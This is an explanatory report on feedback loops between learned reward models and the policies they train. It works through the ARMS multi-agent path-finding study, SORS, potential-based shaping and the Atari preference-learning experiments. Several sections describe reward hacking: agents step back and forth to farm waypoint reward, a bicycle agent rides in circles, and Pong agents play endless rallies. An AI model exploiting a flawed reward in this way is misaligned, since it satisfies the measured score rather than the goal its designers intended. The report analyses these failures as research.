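# Feedback loops between a learned reward model and the policy it trains

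## The loop and its parts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. For many tasks nobody can write a formula that gives the right rewards, so engineers train a second program, a reward model, to supply them. The reward model often learns from recordings of the same agent it later scores, so each program affects what the other learns. When this goes badly, the two can settle together on poor behaviour or keep changing without settling.

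### Policies, returns and learned rewards

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each available action. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did over a stretch of time, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return. Training aims for a high average return. Policy gradients, a common family of methods, sample some trajectories and make the actions that did better than expected more probable. They directly score only the actions that appear in the sample.

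A language model fits the same scheme, with the model as the policy and one written answer as a trajectory. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the usual simplifications: the whole answer gets one score, rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and the next prompt comes from a dataset rather than depending on the model's actions.

A learned reward can help when a good reward exists but is sparse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may get a single reward after hundreds of reasoning steps, and that reward does not show which step earned it. A learned reward can score the steps in between. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026), for instance, fits a reward for every step, meant to rank trajectories in the same order as the sparse rewards from the environment.

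In other tasks nobody can write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people wanted. A person could score all the behaviour instead, but reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much to score by hand. So people judge a small sample, and the reward model extends their judgements to the rest. Either way, the reward model only approximates the true reward, the standard by which people finally judge the behaviour.

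### Four steps

The loop runs as follows.

1. The policy acts and produces trajectories.
2. A person, the environment or another program ranks or scores some of them.
3. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to those judgements.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's new scores, and the changed policy goes back to step 1.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel, with trajectories, comparisons and updated parameters passing between them. With language models, developers more often run them one after another. Some collect comparisons once, fit the reward model, train the policy and release it. This single pass is not a loop, because the reward model is never retrained on the policy's later outputs.

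A reward model is least accurate on behaviour unlike its training data, and training tends to move the policy towards such behaviour. The usual remedy is to collect fresh judgements on the new behaviour and refit the reward model, which closes the loop. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how features that the reward model overrates can then become steadily more common in the data, while features it underrates disappear. Once the policy has stopped producing varied alternatives, further feedback can do little to correct the errors, since nobody can judge behaviour that never appears. This is a loss of coverage, which is how much of the relevant behaviour appears in the reward model's training data.

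### Turning comparisons into scores

Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people can compare two short clips more easily than they can give either one a number. To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models use a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, after a statistics paper of 1952. Let R(A) be the reward model's output summed over the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

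P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model gives clip A the rewards 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, which sum to 1.5, and gives clip B 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. The gap is 1, so P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If the judge picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and fitting widens the gap a little. If the judge picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and fitting narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip and moves the two totals closer together.

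The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. This matters in a loop because if every clip contains the same fault, no comparison between clips can penalise it, however careful the judge. The reward model can learn to prefer clips without the fault only if some clips lack it.

### Exploration and the entropy bonus

Exploration means trying behaviour that the policy does not currently rank highest. A policy that samples actions from its own probabilities explores a little by default, but training reduces this exploration because each success makes the successful action more likely and the others less likely. The policy can converge on an action that succeeded early, before it has tried enough alternatives.

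The usual counterweight is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices: H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the available actions and p is the probability of each. Four equally likely actions give H = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A policy that takes one of the four 97% of the time, and each of the others 1% of the time, has H ≈ 0.17. With the bonus, training no longer maximises the average return alone but

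average return + α × average entropy.

(Textbooks often write β for both this coefficient and that of the KL penalty below; this report uses α here to distinguish them.) Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the bonus to discourage early convergence on poor policies that always take the same action, and credited the idea to Williams and Peng (1991).

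The larger the coefficient α, the more reward the policy must gain to justify concentrating on fewer actions. For a single decision with the four actions above and α = 0.1, the even-handed policy receives about 0.12 more in bonus than the concentrated one, so concentrating is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than that. At α = 0.01, the threshold drops to about 0.012. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy may commit early and stop exploring if α is too small, and it stays too random to use the good actions it has found if α is too large.

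For language models, the usable range can be narrow. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) names the two ways of missing it: entropy collapse, in which the policy gives almost the same output every time, and entropy explosion, in which its output becomes too random and training becomes unstable. Long answers make this worse, according to *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026). When an answer runs to thousands of tokens (the word-pieces language models write in), a growing share of the exploration encouraged by a bonus that is harmless in short answers falls outside any sensible line of reasoning.

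Exploration matters more when the reward changes, because a policy that has narrowed under an earlier reward model may never sample the behaviour that the current one would favour. Christiano and colleagues faced this problem in their robotics tasks, where their training algorithm relied on limiting the size of each policy update to maintain exploration. That can be too little when the reward changes, so they adjusted the entropy bonus, the only setting of the algorithm they changed. Exploration also widens the reward model's training data, so too little of it harms both the policy and the reward model.

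The behaviour a reward model is trained on also depends on where its data comes from. On-policy data is produced by the current policy. Lambert notes that people who tune language models on preferences use the term more loosely, for text from the same version of the model, even if some training has happened since. On-policy data trains the reward model on the behaviour it is about to score. But it covers only what the policy currently does, and older trajectories or a separate source may be the only record of other behaviour.

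### The KL penalty

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward in use through behaviour its designers did not want. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls, often after improving at first. Both can happen without a loop, when the reward model is never retrained, and the familiar curves showing the two scores diverging come from training against a fixed reward model.

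The standard brake is a penalty on how far the policy moves from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short, measures the distance: KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the policy gives an answer and q the probability that the reference gives it. Training then maximises

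average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem for a fixed reward model. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to q × exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose the reference writes a certain answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it one point above everything else. The best policy writes that answer about 2.7% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1. If the extra point was the reward model's mistake, it barely changes the policy's output at β = 1 but dominates it at β = 0.1.

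The KL penalty acts as an exploration bonus only when the reference spreads its choices evenly over n options. The KL then equals ln n minus the policy's entropy, so penalising KL rewards entropy. With any other reference, the penalty preserves that reference's preferences, and if the reference rarely tries some useful behaviour, the penalty gives the policy no incentive to try it. The reference can also change during training. Some developers use a checkpoint from an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, and if they replace it every round, a policy that moves only a short distance each round can still end up far from where it began.

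### Lock-in, behavioural cycles and training oscillation

Writers on these loops use words like "stuck", "cycling" and "oscillating" for several different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

Lock-in means that the policy and the reward model have settled on inferior behaviour and further training does not dislodge them. The policy produces only a narrow range of trajectories, the reward model learns to discriminate within that range, and its scores do not push the policy outside it. Establishing lock-in requires knowing that better behaviour was available and that more rounds of training failed to reach it. Low variety is not enough, since a policy whose entropy has collapsed onto the right answer is not locked in. A policy may also be locked in while rotating among several equally bad behaviours.

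A behavioural cycle is a pattern that repeats within one episode, such as an agent stepping back and forth between the same two squares. One recorded episode is enough to show it. The policy producing it may keep the same action probabilities as training continues.

In training oscillation, the policy changes back and forth from one round to the next. For example, a reward model might overrate behaviour X. The policy learns X, judges rate it poorly, and the refitted reward model then scores behaviour Y higher. If Y is also flawed and the old judgements on X are no longer in the data, the next refit may favour X again. Each snapshot of the policy could look sensible on its own, so detecting the oscillation requires comparing snapshots from several rounds.

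A locked-in policy may produce cyclic behaviour. Abboud and Gal's path-finding agents step back and forth within an episode because they follow a policy that has stopped improving. Abboud and Gal fairly describe this movement as oscillatory, but it is an example of lock-in rather than training oscillation.

### Where the labels come from

It matters a great deal who does the judging in step 2, although the diagram of the loop looks the same whoever does it. The judgements may carry an outside signal, meaning information about the true reward that the policy did not produce, such as human comparisons, rewards from the environment, or answers checked against a key. Such a signal can contradict the policy, but it covers only behaviour that somebody has submitted to the judge.

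In other loops the policy supplies the labels too. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses one called test-time reinforcement learning, which samples a group of answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority, so there is no separate reward network to fit. In a close variant, also from the paper, the reward for an answer is the probability that a second sample from the same policy matches it. If the policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Only A's reward is above the average, so training makes A more common and B and C rarer. This raises A's reward further, and the process continues until only A remains. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so this happens even if the correct answer is B.

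Many loops fall between these. Yang and colleagues describe a method in which an earlier checkpoint of the model under training labels the preferences, so the judge and the policy are closely related models. A reward model fitted to human comparisons still carries some outside signal long after people stop labeling, but that signal becomes less informative about the policy as the policy changes. Whether the reward comes from a separate network is a poor guide to how self-generated it is. A better test is to trace the labels to their source and see how much information about the true reward still enters the loop, and how recent it is.

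## Path-finding agents that learned to step back and forth

In May 2026 Abboud and Gal used a method called ARMS (Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems) to train groups of simulated agents to walk to goals on a grid, and many of the agents ended up stepping back and forth between the same two squares. ARMS ranks the agents' trajectories by the environment's own rewards and adds new rankings throughout training, so the loop got stuck even though it kept receiving outside signal. ARMS extends a single-agent method that is supported by a theorem, and the problem starts where the training program differs from what the theorem describes.

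### SORS, the single-agent method

*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) introduces SORS, a method meant to speed up learning where rewards are rare. SORS alternates between updating a reward network and updating the policy. It stores the agent's trajectories in a buffer. To update the reward network, it draws pairs of trajectories, ranks each pair by which earned more of the environment's sparse reward, and fits the network to these rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the network's output, which provides a reward at every step. The policy never trains on the sparse reward itself, which is used only to rank trajectories.

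The SORS experiments used six simulated robots, including a hopper and a humanoid, and delivered the accumulated reward only once every 20 steps. The reward network took 100 gradient steps after every 1,000 steps in the environment. SORS learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the delayed reward in all six tasks, and in five of them it did at least about as well as training on the original, undelayed reward.

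Replacing a reward function is risky because the new one may favour different behaviour. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all possible trajectories in the same order of discounted return. The paper's theorem is that equivalent reward functions have exactly the same optimal policies in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

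The proof turns on the fact that choosing the best action comes down to comparing trajectories. Take any situation s. In a deterministic environment, the most that the agent can earn after an action a is the return of the best single trajectory that begins with a. So

a is optimal in s if, for every other action b, the best trajectory starting with a ranks at least as high as the best one starting with b.

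This condition depends only on how the reward ranks trajectories. Another reward that ranks them the same way meets it in the same cases, so the same actions are optimal under both rewards in every situation.

Determinism matters here because when outcomes are random, actions are compared by their average returns, which depend on the sizes of the returns as well as their order. Suppose action A always returns 5, while action B returns 8 or 0 with equal probability. A is better because B averages 4. If the 8 becomes 20, the three outcomes keep the same order, but B averages 10 and is now better.

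### From one agent to many

When several agents share a map, an agent's best move depends on what the others do, so no policy is optimal by itself. Abboud and Gal therefore work with Nash equilibria, combinations of policies where no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

Their proof fixes the policies of all agents but one. The other agents then become part of that agent's environment, so it faces a single-agent problem to which the SORS theorem applies. Swapping its reward for an equivalent one therefore leaves its best responses to the others unchanged. The same argument works for each agent and for any policies of the others. Since an equilibrium is a combination of mutual best responses, the swap preserves the whole set of equilibria.

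This result has two limits. First, the frozen environment is deterministic only if the frozen agents choose their moves deterministically. ARMS agents sample their moves at random, and the entropy bonus that later helped them also made them sample more widely, which took them further from the theorem's assumptions. Second, preserving the set of equilibria does not determine which one the agents reach. If two agents wait face to face in a corridor one square wide, with no other way round, neither gains by moving alone, so this deadlock is an equilibrium under the original reward and every equivalent one.

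### Ranking every trajectory, or only the visited ones

The larger problem is that the theorem assumes the two rewards agree on all possible trajectories, while the loss covers only pairs drawn from the buffer. A reward network can rank every pair in the buffer correctly and still give arbitrary scores to behaviour the agents have never tried. Memarian and colleagues concede that their experiments do not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

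The ARMS buffer holds 16,384 trajectory segments of 16 steps each, but it can still miss useful behaviour that the policy rarely produces. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an agent needs to back four squares out of a corridor so that another agent can pass, the policy makes each of these moves with probability 0.02, and each segment offers one opportunity. The chance of all four moves in a row is 0.02⁴, or 0.00000016, so a full buffer would hold about 0.003 examples on average. If each move were ten times more likely, with probability 0.2, the sequence would be ten thousand times more likely, with probability 0.0016, and the buffer would hold about 26 examples.

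A rare example would not stay long either, since ARMS replaces half of the buffer between one reward update and the next.

The rankings are also unreliable. Abboud and Gal released the environment reward only every 20 steps, which is longer than a segment, so a fifth of the segments contain no reward and any two of those tie. When a segment does contain a reward, that reward covers the previous 20 steps, and on average more than half of those came before the segment began. One segment can therefore outrank another because of what the agent did just beforehand. With a 30-step delay, nearly half of the segments contain no reward, yet ARMS with 16 agents still collected about twice as much reward as competing methods, so the network was learning something useful from poor labels.

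### The experiment

The agents trained in groups of 8, 16 or 32 on one map of 20 by 20 squares, with obstacles on 30% of the squares. At each step, an agent stays put or moves to a neighbouring square. When it reaches its goal, it gets a new one. Each episode lasts 256 steps.

ARMS takes its observations and most of its settings from Follower, the path-finding system that Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues described in *Learn to Follow* (2023). Each agent sees an 11 by 11 window around itself. A planning program finds a route to the agent's goal and marks the squares along it as waypoints. Follower's planner avoids walls but ignores the other agents, so the policy has to learn to follow the route and get past any agents in the way. The environment gives a reward of +0.01 for each move onto a waypoint.

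All agents share one policy network and one reward network. The reward network uses a single agent's view to give each of the five possible actions a reward between −0.1 and +0.1. Abboud and Gal ran every experiment with two variants of PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. During training, IPPO (independent PPO) estimates future rewards from each agent's own observations, while MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) uses a central estimator for the group. The two baselines for ARMS were the delayed reward alone and the delayed reward plus a hand-designed bonus for getting closer to the goal.

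Agents trained with ARMS collected much more reward than the others. With 32 agents and IPPO, the total undelayed waypoint reward was 2,072 with ARMS, 1,077 with the hand-designed bonus and 1,023 with neither. With 16 agents, the totals were 2,156, 1,307 and 1,213.

Throughput is the total number of goals that all agents reach, divided by the length of the episode. The next table gives the throughput of ARMS policies at two values of the exploration (entropy) coefficient α, as mean ± standard deviation. The figures in brackets are the means converted to goals per 256-step episode for the whole group.

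| Algorithm | Agents | α = 0.023 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 8 | 0.002 ± 0.003 (0.5) | 0.034 ± 0.041 (8.7) |
| IPPO | 16 | 0.002 ± 0.004 (0.5) | 0.031 ± 0.036 (7.9) |
| IPPO | 32 | 0.010 ± 0.009 (2.6) | 0.118 ± 0.043 (30.2) |
| MAPPO | 8 | 0.003 ± 0.004 (0.8) | 0.005 ± 0.006 (1.3) |
| MAPPO | 16 | 0.006 ± 0.006 (1.5) | 0.044 ± 0.053 (11.3) |
| MAPPO | 32 | 0.005 ± 0.005 (1.3) | 0.116 ± 0.037 (29.7) |

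At the lower coefficient, used for the reward totals above, 32 IPPO agents together reached fewer than three goals in an episode. At the higher coefficient, they reached about 30, or roughly one each. With MAPPO and 8 agents, raising the coefficient fifteenfold changed almost nothing.

These numbers warrant some caution because the standard deviation is larger than the mean in several rows, and each entry describes a single trained policy, the one from the run with the median reward total. The spread across evaluation episodes therefore doesn't measure how much training runs differ.

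The score of 0.118 is also poor. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026), a learned policy reaches a throughput of about 2.17 with 32 agents and 0.61 with 8, on 128 small random maps with episodes of the same length. The comparison is loose, since the maps and the training differ. But the random maps in *POGEMA* (2024), the benchmark platform on which ARMS also runs, measure 17 to 21 squares a side, so the scale is about right. The repaired ARMS policies reach around 5% of the learned policy's throughput with 32 agents. More exploration got the agents moving, but they were still very bad at finding their way.

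### High reward, hardly any goals

Agents that almost never reached a destination collected the most reward because they could earn the waypoint reward repeatedly. Suppose an agent stands on square A and its route leads through B. It earns 0.01 for stepping to B and nothing for stepping back to A. Follower's planner draws a new route whenever an agent leaves the old one, and the new route from A runs through B again, so the next step to B earns another 0.01. Half of all moves earn this reward, which adds up to 1.28 over an episode.

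An agent that walks its routes unhindered would earn a reward of about 2.56 and reach goal after goal, while one stuck behind another agent earns nothing. Stepping back and forth earns something in between, so a group that learns it early can outscore groups that have barely learned to follow a route. Abboud and Gal rightly describe this as reward hacking. If the true reward is the number of goals reached, the hack exploits the environment's waypoint rewards, which existed before anyone fitted a reward network.

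The reward network makes the back-and-forth movement persist, according to the paper. Early in training, the agents keep colliding and blocking one another, so the reward network trains on a narrow range of behavior, and its scores then keep the policy within that range. Because all agents share one policy, they all learn the same bad habits.

In another invented example, which ignores the delay, a blocked agent earns 0 over a 16-step segment, an agent stepping back and forth earns 0.08, and an agent walking its route earns 0.16. If the buffer contains only the first two kinds of segment, every comparison correctly favours stepping back and forth. The failure comes from the lack of comparisons with walking, which would have ranked walking highest.

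The same doubt about what the reward measures applies to another result. On 50 maps unseen in training, with the higher coefficient, 32 IPPO agents trained with ARMS had about 4.3 collisions per step, against 6.6 and 7.8 for the baselines. Abboud and Gal take this as a sign of better coordination, which it may be, but they did not report throughput on those maps, and agents that travel less also collide less.

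### Potential-based shaping and the bicycle that rode in circles

Agents that collect reward by moving in loops are an old problem in reward design. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). On each lap, it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

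The lectures are about a remedy by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Adding an extra reward to guide an agent is called reward shaping, and they traced several of its known bugs to extra rewards of the wrong form. The right form starts from a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, for instance minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the designer adds

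F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the environment's reward. With no discounting (γ = 1), this is just the rise in potential. Going back costs exactly what going forward earned, and any loop adds up to zero because it ends at the potential where it began.

With discounting, the intermediate terms still cancel, so over T moves the extra rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. As T grows, the first term approaches zero (provided the potential is bounded), leaving −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent started, so it can't change which policy is best. At every later choice, shaping lowers the long-run value of each action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

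Klassen gives a simplified version of the bicycle problem. Reaching the goal at the end of a row of states gives a reward of 100, and any other move gives −1. With a bonus of 3 for each forward move, stepping forward nets +2 and stepping back nets −1, so the agent can gain +1 per round trip forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state toward the goal, stepping forward still nets +2, but stepping back nets −4. A round trip then nets −2, the same as without shaping.

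The waypoint reward in ARMS has the same flaw as the bicycle reward: it rewards progress without penalizing retreat. A designer could fix this by rewarding each goal reached and adding a shaping term with a potential of −0.01 times the number of waypoints left. With γ = 1, stepping to B would then add 0.01 to the reward, and stepping back would subtract 0.01.

One of Abboud and Gal's baselines already used potential-based shaping. They based its hand-designed bonus on the distance to the goal, counted in horizontal plus vertical squares, and added it to the waypoint reward. Shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies of the underlying reward, even if that reward is flawed. A round trip between A and B earns nothing from the bonus but still earns 0.01 from the waypoint, so agents in the baseline could also learn to step back and forth.

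Memarian and colleagues considered using their learned reward as a potential, which would have kept the 1999 guarantee without having to rank all trajectories. They decided against it because the effect of a potential can be "learned away". Many algorithms maintain Q-values, which are estimates of the long-run reward that follows each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start out at the potential. This kind of shaping therefore acts like a choice of initial estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Memarian and colleagues wanted a dense reward that would last throughout training, so they replaced the environment's reward altogether.

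The drawback of that choice in a feedback loop is that mistakes in a replacement reward last until the network trains on data that exposes them, whereas mistakes in a head start fade along with it. Memarian and colleagues cite a later proof that a potential can change during training without altering the optimal policy, but the proof does not establish that the learner remains stable while its reward keeps changing. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of shaping methods and describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

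### Was the feedback loop to blame?

More exploration led to more goals, clearly so in five of the six settings. Abboud and Gal take this as evidence of a feedback loop, but it also fits several other explanations.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the waypoint reward alone caused the stepping back and forth. It rewards that movement whether or not anyone trains a reward network, and too little exploration can trap a policy under a fixed reward as well. Ruling this out would require the throughput of agents trained without the network. The paper's conclusion states that ARMS policies complete tasks more often than the baseline, but the throughput table covers only ARMS.

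Follower provides a partial control. Skrynnik and colleagues used the same +0.01 waypoint reward and the same coefficient of 0.023 with no learned reward, and throughput rose over the course of training. That reward and coefficient therefore do not always make a policy step back and forth. But almost everything else differed. Follower's agents received their rewards without delay, trained in groups of 128 and 256 on mazes, and trained for a billion steps, whereas ARMS agents took about 4 million actions in total. Skrynnik and colleagues had also tuned the coefficient between 0.01 and 0.05 to maximize throughput. The delayed rewards or short training in ARMS could explain its failure even if the reward network played no part.

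The behaviour is fully locked in only if further training fails to dislodge it, and the training here was short. Near-zero throughput after 4 million actions makes lock-in plausible, but a much longer run with throughput still at 0.023 would be better evidence.

A more mundane explanation is the size of the rewards. Five equally likely actions have an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61, so at α = 0.023 the bonus for acting completely at random is about 0.037 per step. That is nearly four times the waypoint reward of 0.01, but well under half of the 0.1 that the ARMS network can give for one action. Abboud and Gal kept Follower's coefficient but switched to a reward up to ten times larger, which may have unintentionally weakened exploration. Raising the coefficient fifteenfold would then mostly restore the old balance. Many implementations of PPO rescale rewards or the estimates derived from them,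 which would cancel much of this effect. But scale did have some effect, because Abboud and Gal also found that shrinking the network's outputs from ±1 to ±0.1 greatly increased the reward the agents collected.

Randomness alone could also explain some of the extra goals reached at 0.35, with no improvement in the learned reward. A random walker will sometimes reach its goal by chance, whereas an agent stepping back and forth between two squares never will. The paper has no random-walk baseline for comparison.

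Two coefficients are also too few to show the shape of the relationship. Throughput might peak between 0.023 and 0.35, or keep rising beyond 0.35. Abboud and Gal plotted collected reward at several coefficients. ARMS beat the baselines at all of them, and its final reward sometimes fell as the coefficient rose. A developer who tuned the coefficient on collected reward might therefore well have picked the setting at which the agents made no progress.

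A few more runs, all scored by goals reached, would separate these explanations:

- Train on the delayed waypoint reward with no reward network, at both coefficients. If the agents fail at 0.023 here too, the failure does not need a loop.
- Swap the reward networks. Freeze the network from a run at 0.35 and train a new policy on it at 0.023, then do the reverse. If the first policy reaches goals and the second does not, the reward network was the problem.
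- Keep the policy at 0.023 but fill part of the buffer with segments from a more random policy. This widens the network's training data and leaves the policy's own exploration as it was.
- Repair the waypoint reward with a potential, so that stepping back and forth earns nothing to begin with.

The swap is the most informative of these because the exploration coefficient in the published experiment affects both what the policy tries and what the reward network receives, and only the effect on the reward network is part of the feedback loop.

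### Does it take many agents?

Abboud and Gal say the failure is specific to multi-agent learning, and their explanation is reasonable. Agents adapt to one another, so a poor pattern such as mutual blocking can become stable, and early collisions keep all the agents' trajectories short and similar.

The paper's results don't fit the crowding explanation well. If crowding caused the failure, 8 agents on a map with about 280 free squares should have done much better than 32, but at the lower coefficient throughput was close to zero for every group size. The only setting that more exploration didn't rescue, MAPPO with 8 agents, was also among the least crowded. And a single agent on an empty map could collect the same rewards by stepping back and forth between two squares.

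Work on single agents offers similar but indirect evidence. In *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024) list SORS among methods that often struggle with early exploration. They did not test SORS itself, but they tested soft actor-critic, the algorithm it is built on, on a task where a car must climb out of a valley. Soft actor-critic explored a fairly narrow range of states and was prone to getting trapped. Their own method encourages exploration by drawing the reward at random from a distribution that narrows as evidence accumulates.

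SORS reported no such collapse in 2021, but it had several protections that ARMS lacked. It began with 2,000 steps of random behaviour in the buffer, averaged the outputs of four reward networks, and used an algorithm that adjusts its own entropy coefficient as it learns. Its tasks also helped. The standard rewards for those simulated robots depend mostly on forward speed, so a step back loses about what the step forward gained, much as it would under a potential. SORS was therefore never tested on a task where stepping back and forth gained reward, and its success is weak evidence that single agents are safe from the collapse. Running ARMS with one agent on the same map at 0.023 would test this directly. If that agent also steps back and forth, the behaviour does not depend on having many agents.

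## Atari players trained on human comparisons

The ARMS agents failed while their reward network was still receiving new rankings. In a better-known failure from 2017, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, and an agent learned to play endless rallies in the video game Pong. When comparisons kept arriving throughout training, an agent trained with the same method played Pong about as well as one trained on the real score.

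### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues used seven Atari games, a standard test in reinforcement learning. They blacked out the on-screen score so the agent could learn the goal only from comparisons. Three processes ran without waiting for one another. One trained the policy, one sent a judge pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and one refitted the reward model to the judge's answers.

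The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The reward was the average of their normalised outputs. To choose the next queries, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most, on the assumption that answers are most useful where the model is unsure. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The method also can't widen coverage much, because every candidate pair comes from the policy's past behaviour.

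In some runs, contractors compared the clips. In most of the others, a program chose whichever clip had earned more points.

### Endless rallies in Pong

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. One version received all of its 5,000 comparisons up front, nearly as many as the 5,500 in the full method, so the main difference was when the comparisons came. In Pong, this version sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

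"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" attributes the players' strange behaviour to the change in the situations a policy visits as it learns. The early comparisons described an untrained player's game, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned to maximise that part.

This could happen in Pong. An untrained player loses almost every point, so its clips show lost points and stretches where nothing happens, but hardly ever a won point. Comparing these clips teaches the reward model that losing a point is bad, but gives it almost no evidence that winning a point is better than continuing the rally. If winning earns nothing extra and every new serve brings another chance to lose, the safest policy is to keep the ball in play forever.

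*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a blog post on the same experiments, gives a slightly different explanation. Once feedback stops, the reward model has to predict rewards for situations nobody has judged, and its predictions may be too high. This would mean that rallies get too much reward, rather than that winning shots get too little, as in the other explanation. Both errors could be present, and the predicted rewards for the two kinds of clip would show which did more damage. New comparisons would address either error, since the judge would see rallies and winning shots once the policy began to produce them.

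The rallies are a behavioural cycle, but they are not lock-in between two learners, because the reward model had stopped learning.

### Precautions against a bad start

In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of random play and trained the reward model on them for 200 epochs before the policy began to learn. They did this to reduce the chance of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. Such a model gives arbitrary rewards, and a policy trained on them for long enough could get stuck in arbitrary behaviour. The paper has no run without the pretraining, so it doesn't measure whether this precaution helped.

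The other precaution was to retune the entropy bonus for the robotics tasks. Christiano et al. set it to 0.01 for every task except a simulated swimmer, which got 0.001. For the Atari games, they kept the usual bonus of 0.01 and scaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05, noting that they could equally have adjusted the bonus and the learning rate. Abboud and Gal may have upset this balance between the reward's scale, the bonus and the learning rate.

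### Frozen and updated reward models

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the reward model stops being updated. They trained agents on nine games, using expert demonstrations and comparisons. In each round, the policy trained for 100,000 steps against a fixed reward model, the judge compared some of the new clips, and the reward model then trained on all the comparisons so far. The full schedule had 500 rounds and 6,800 comparisons.

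The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in three. Its training should have been easier, since the original agent's early rewards came from a barely trained model.

The table gives average game scores for agents trained with an updated reward model and for agents trained on the true score. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the scores for agents trained with a frozen reward model but didn't give the numbers, so the last column gives their conclusion in words.

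| Game | Updated reward model | True score as reward | Frozen reward model, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | not significantly better than updated |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | not significantly better |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | not significantly better |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | much worse |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | not significantly better |
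| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | much worse |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | not significantly better |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | not significantly better |

In Private Eye, the most striking case, agents whose reward model was updated during training outscored agents trained on the true score. But when the best of those reward models was frozen and used to train a new agent, that agent performed poorly.

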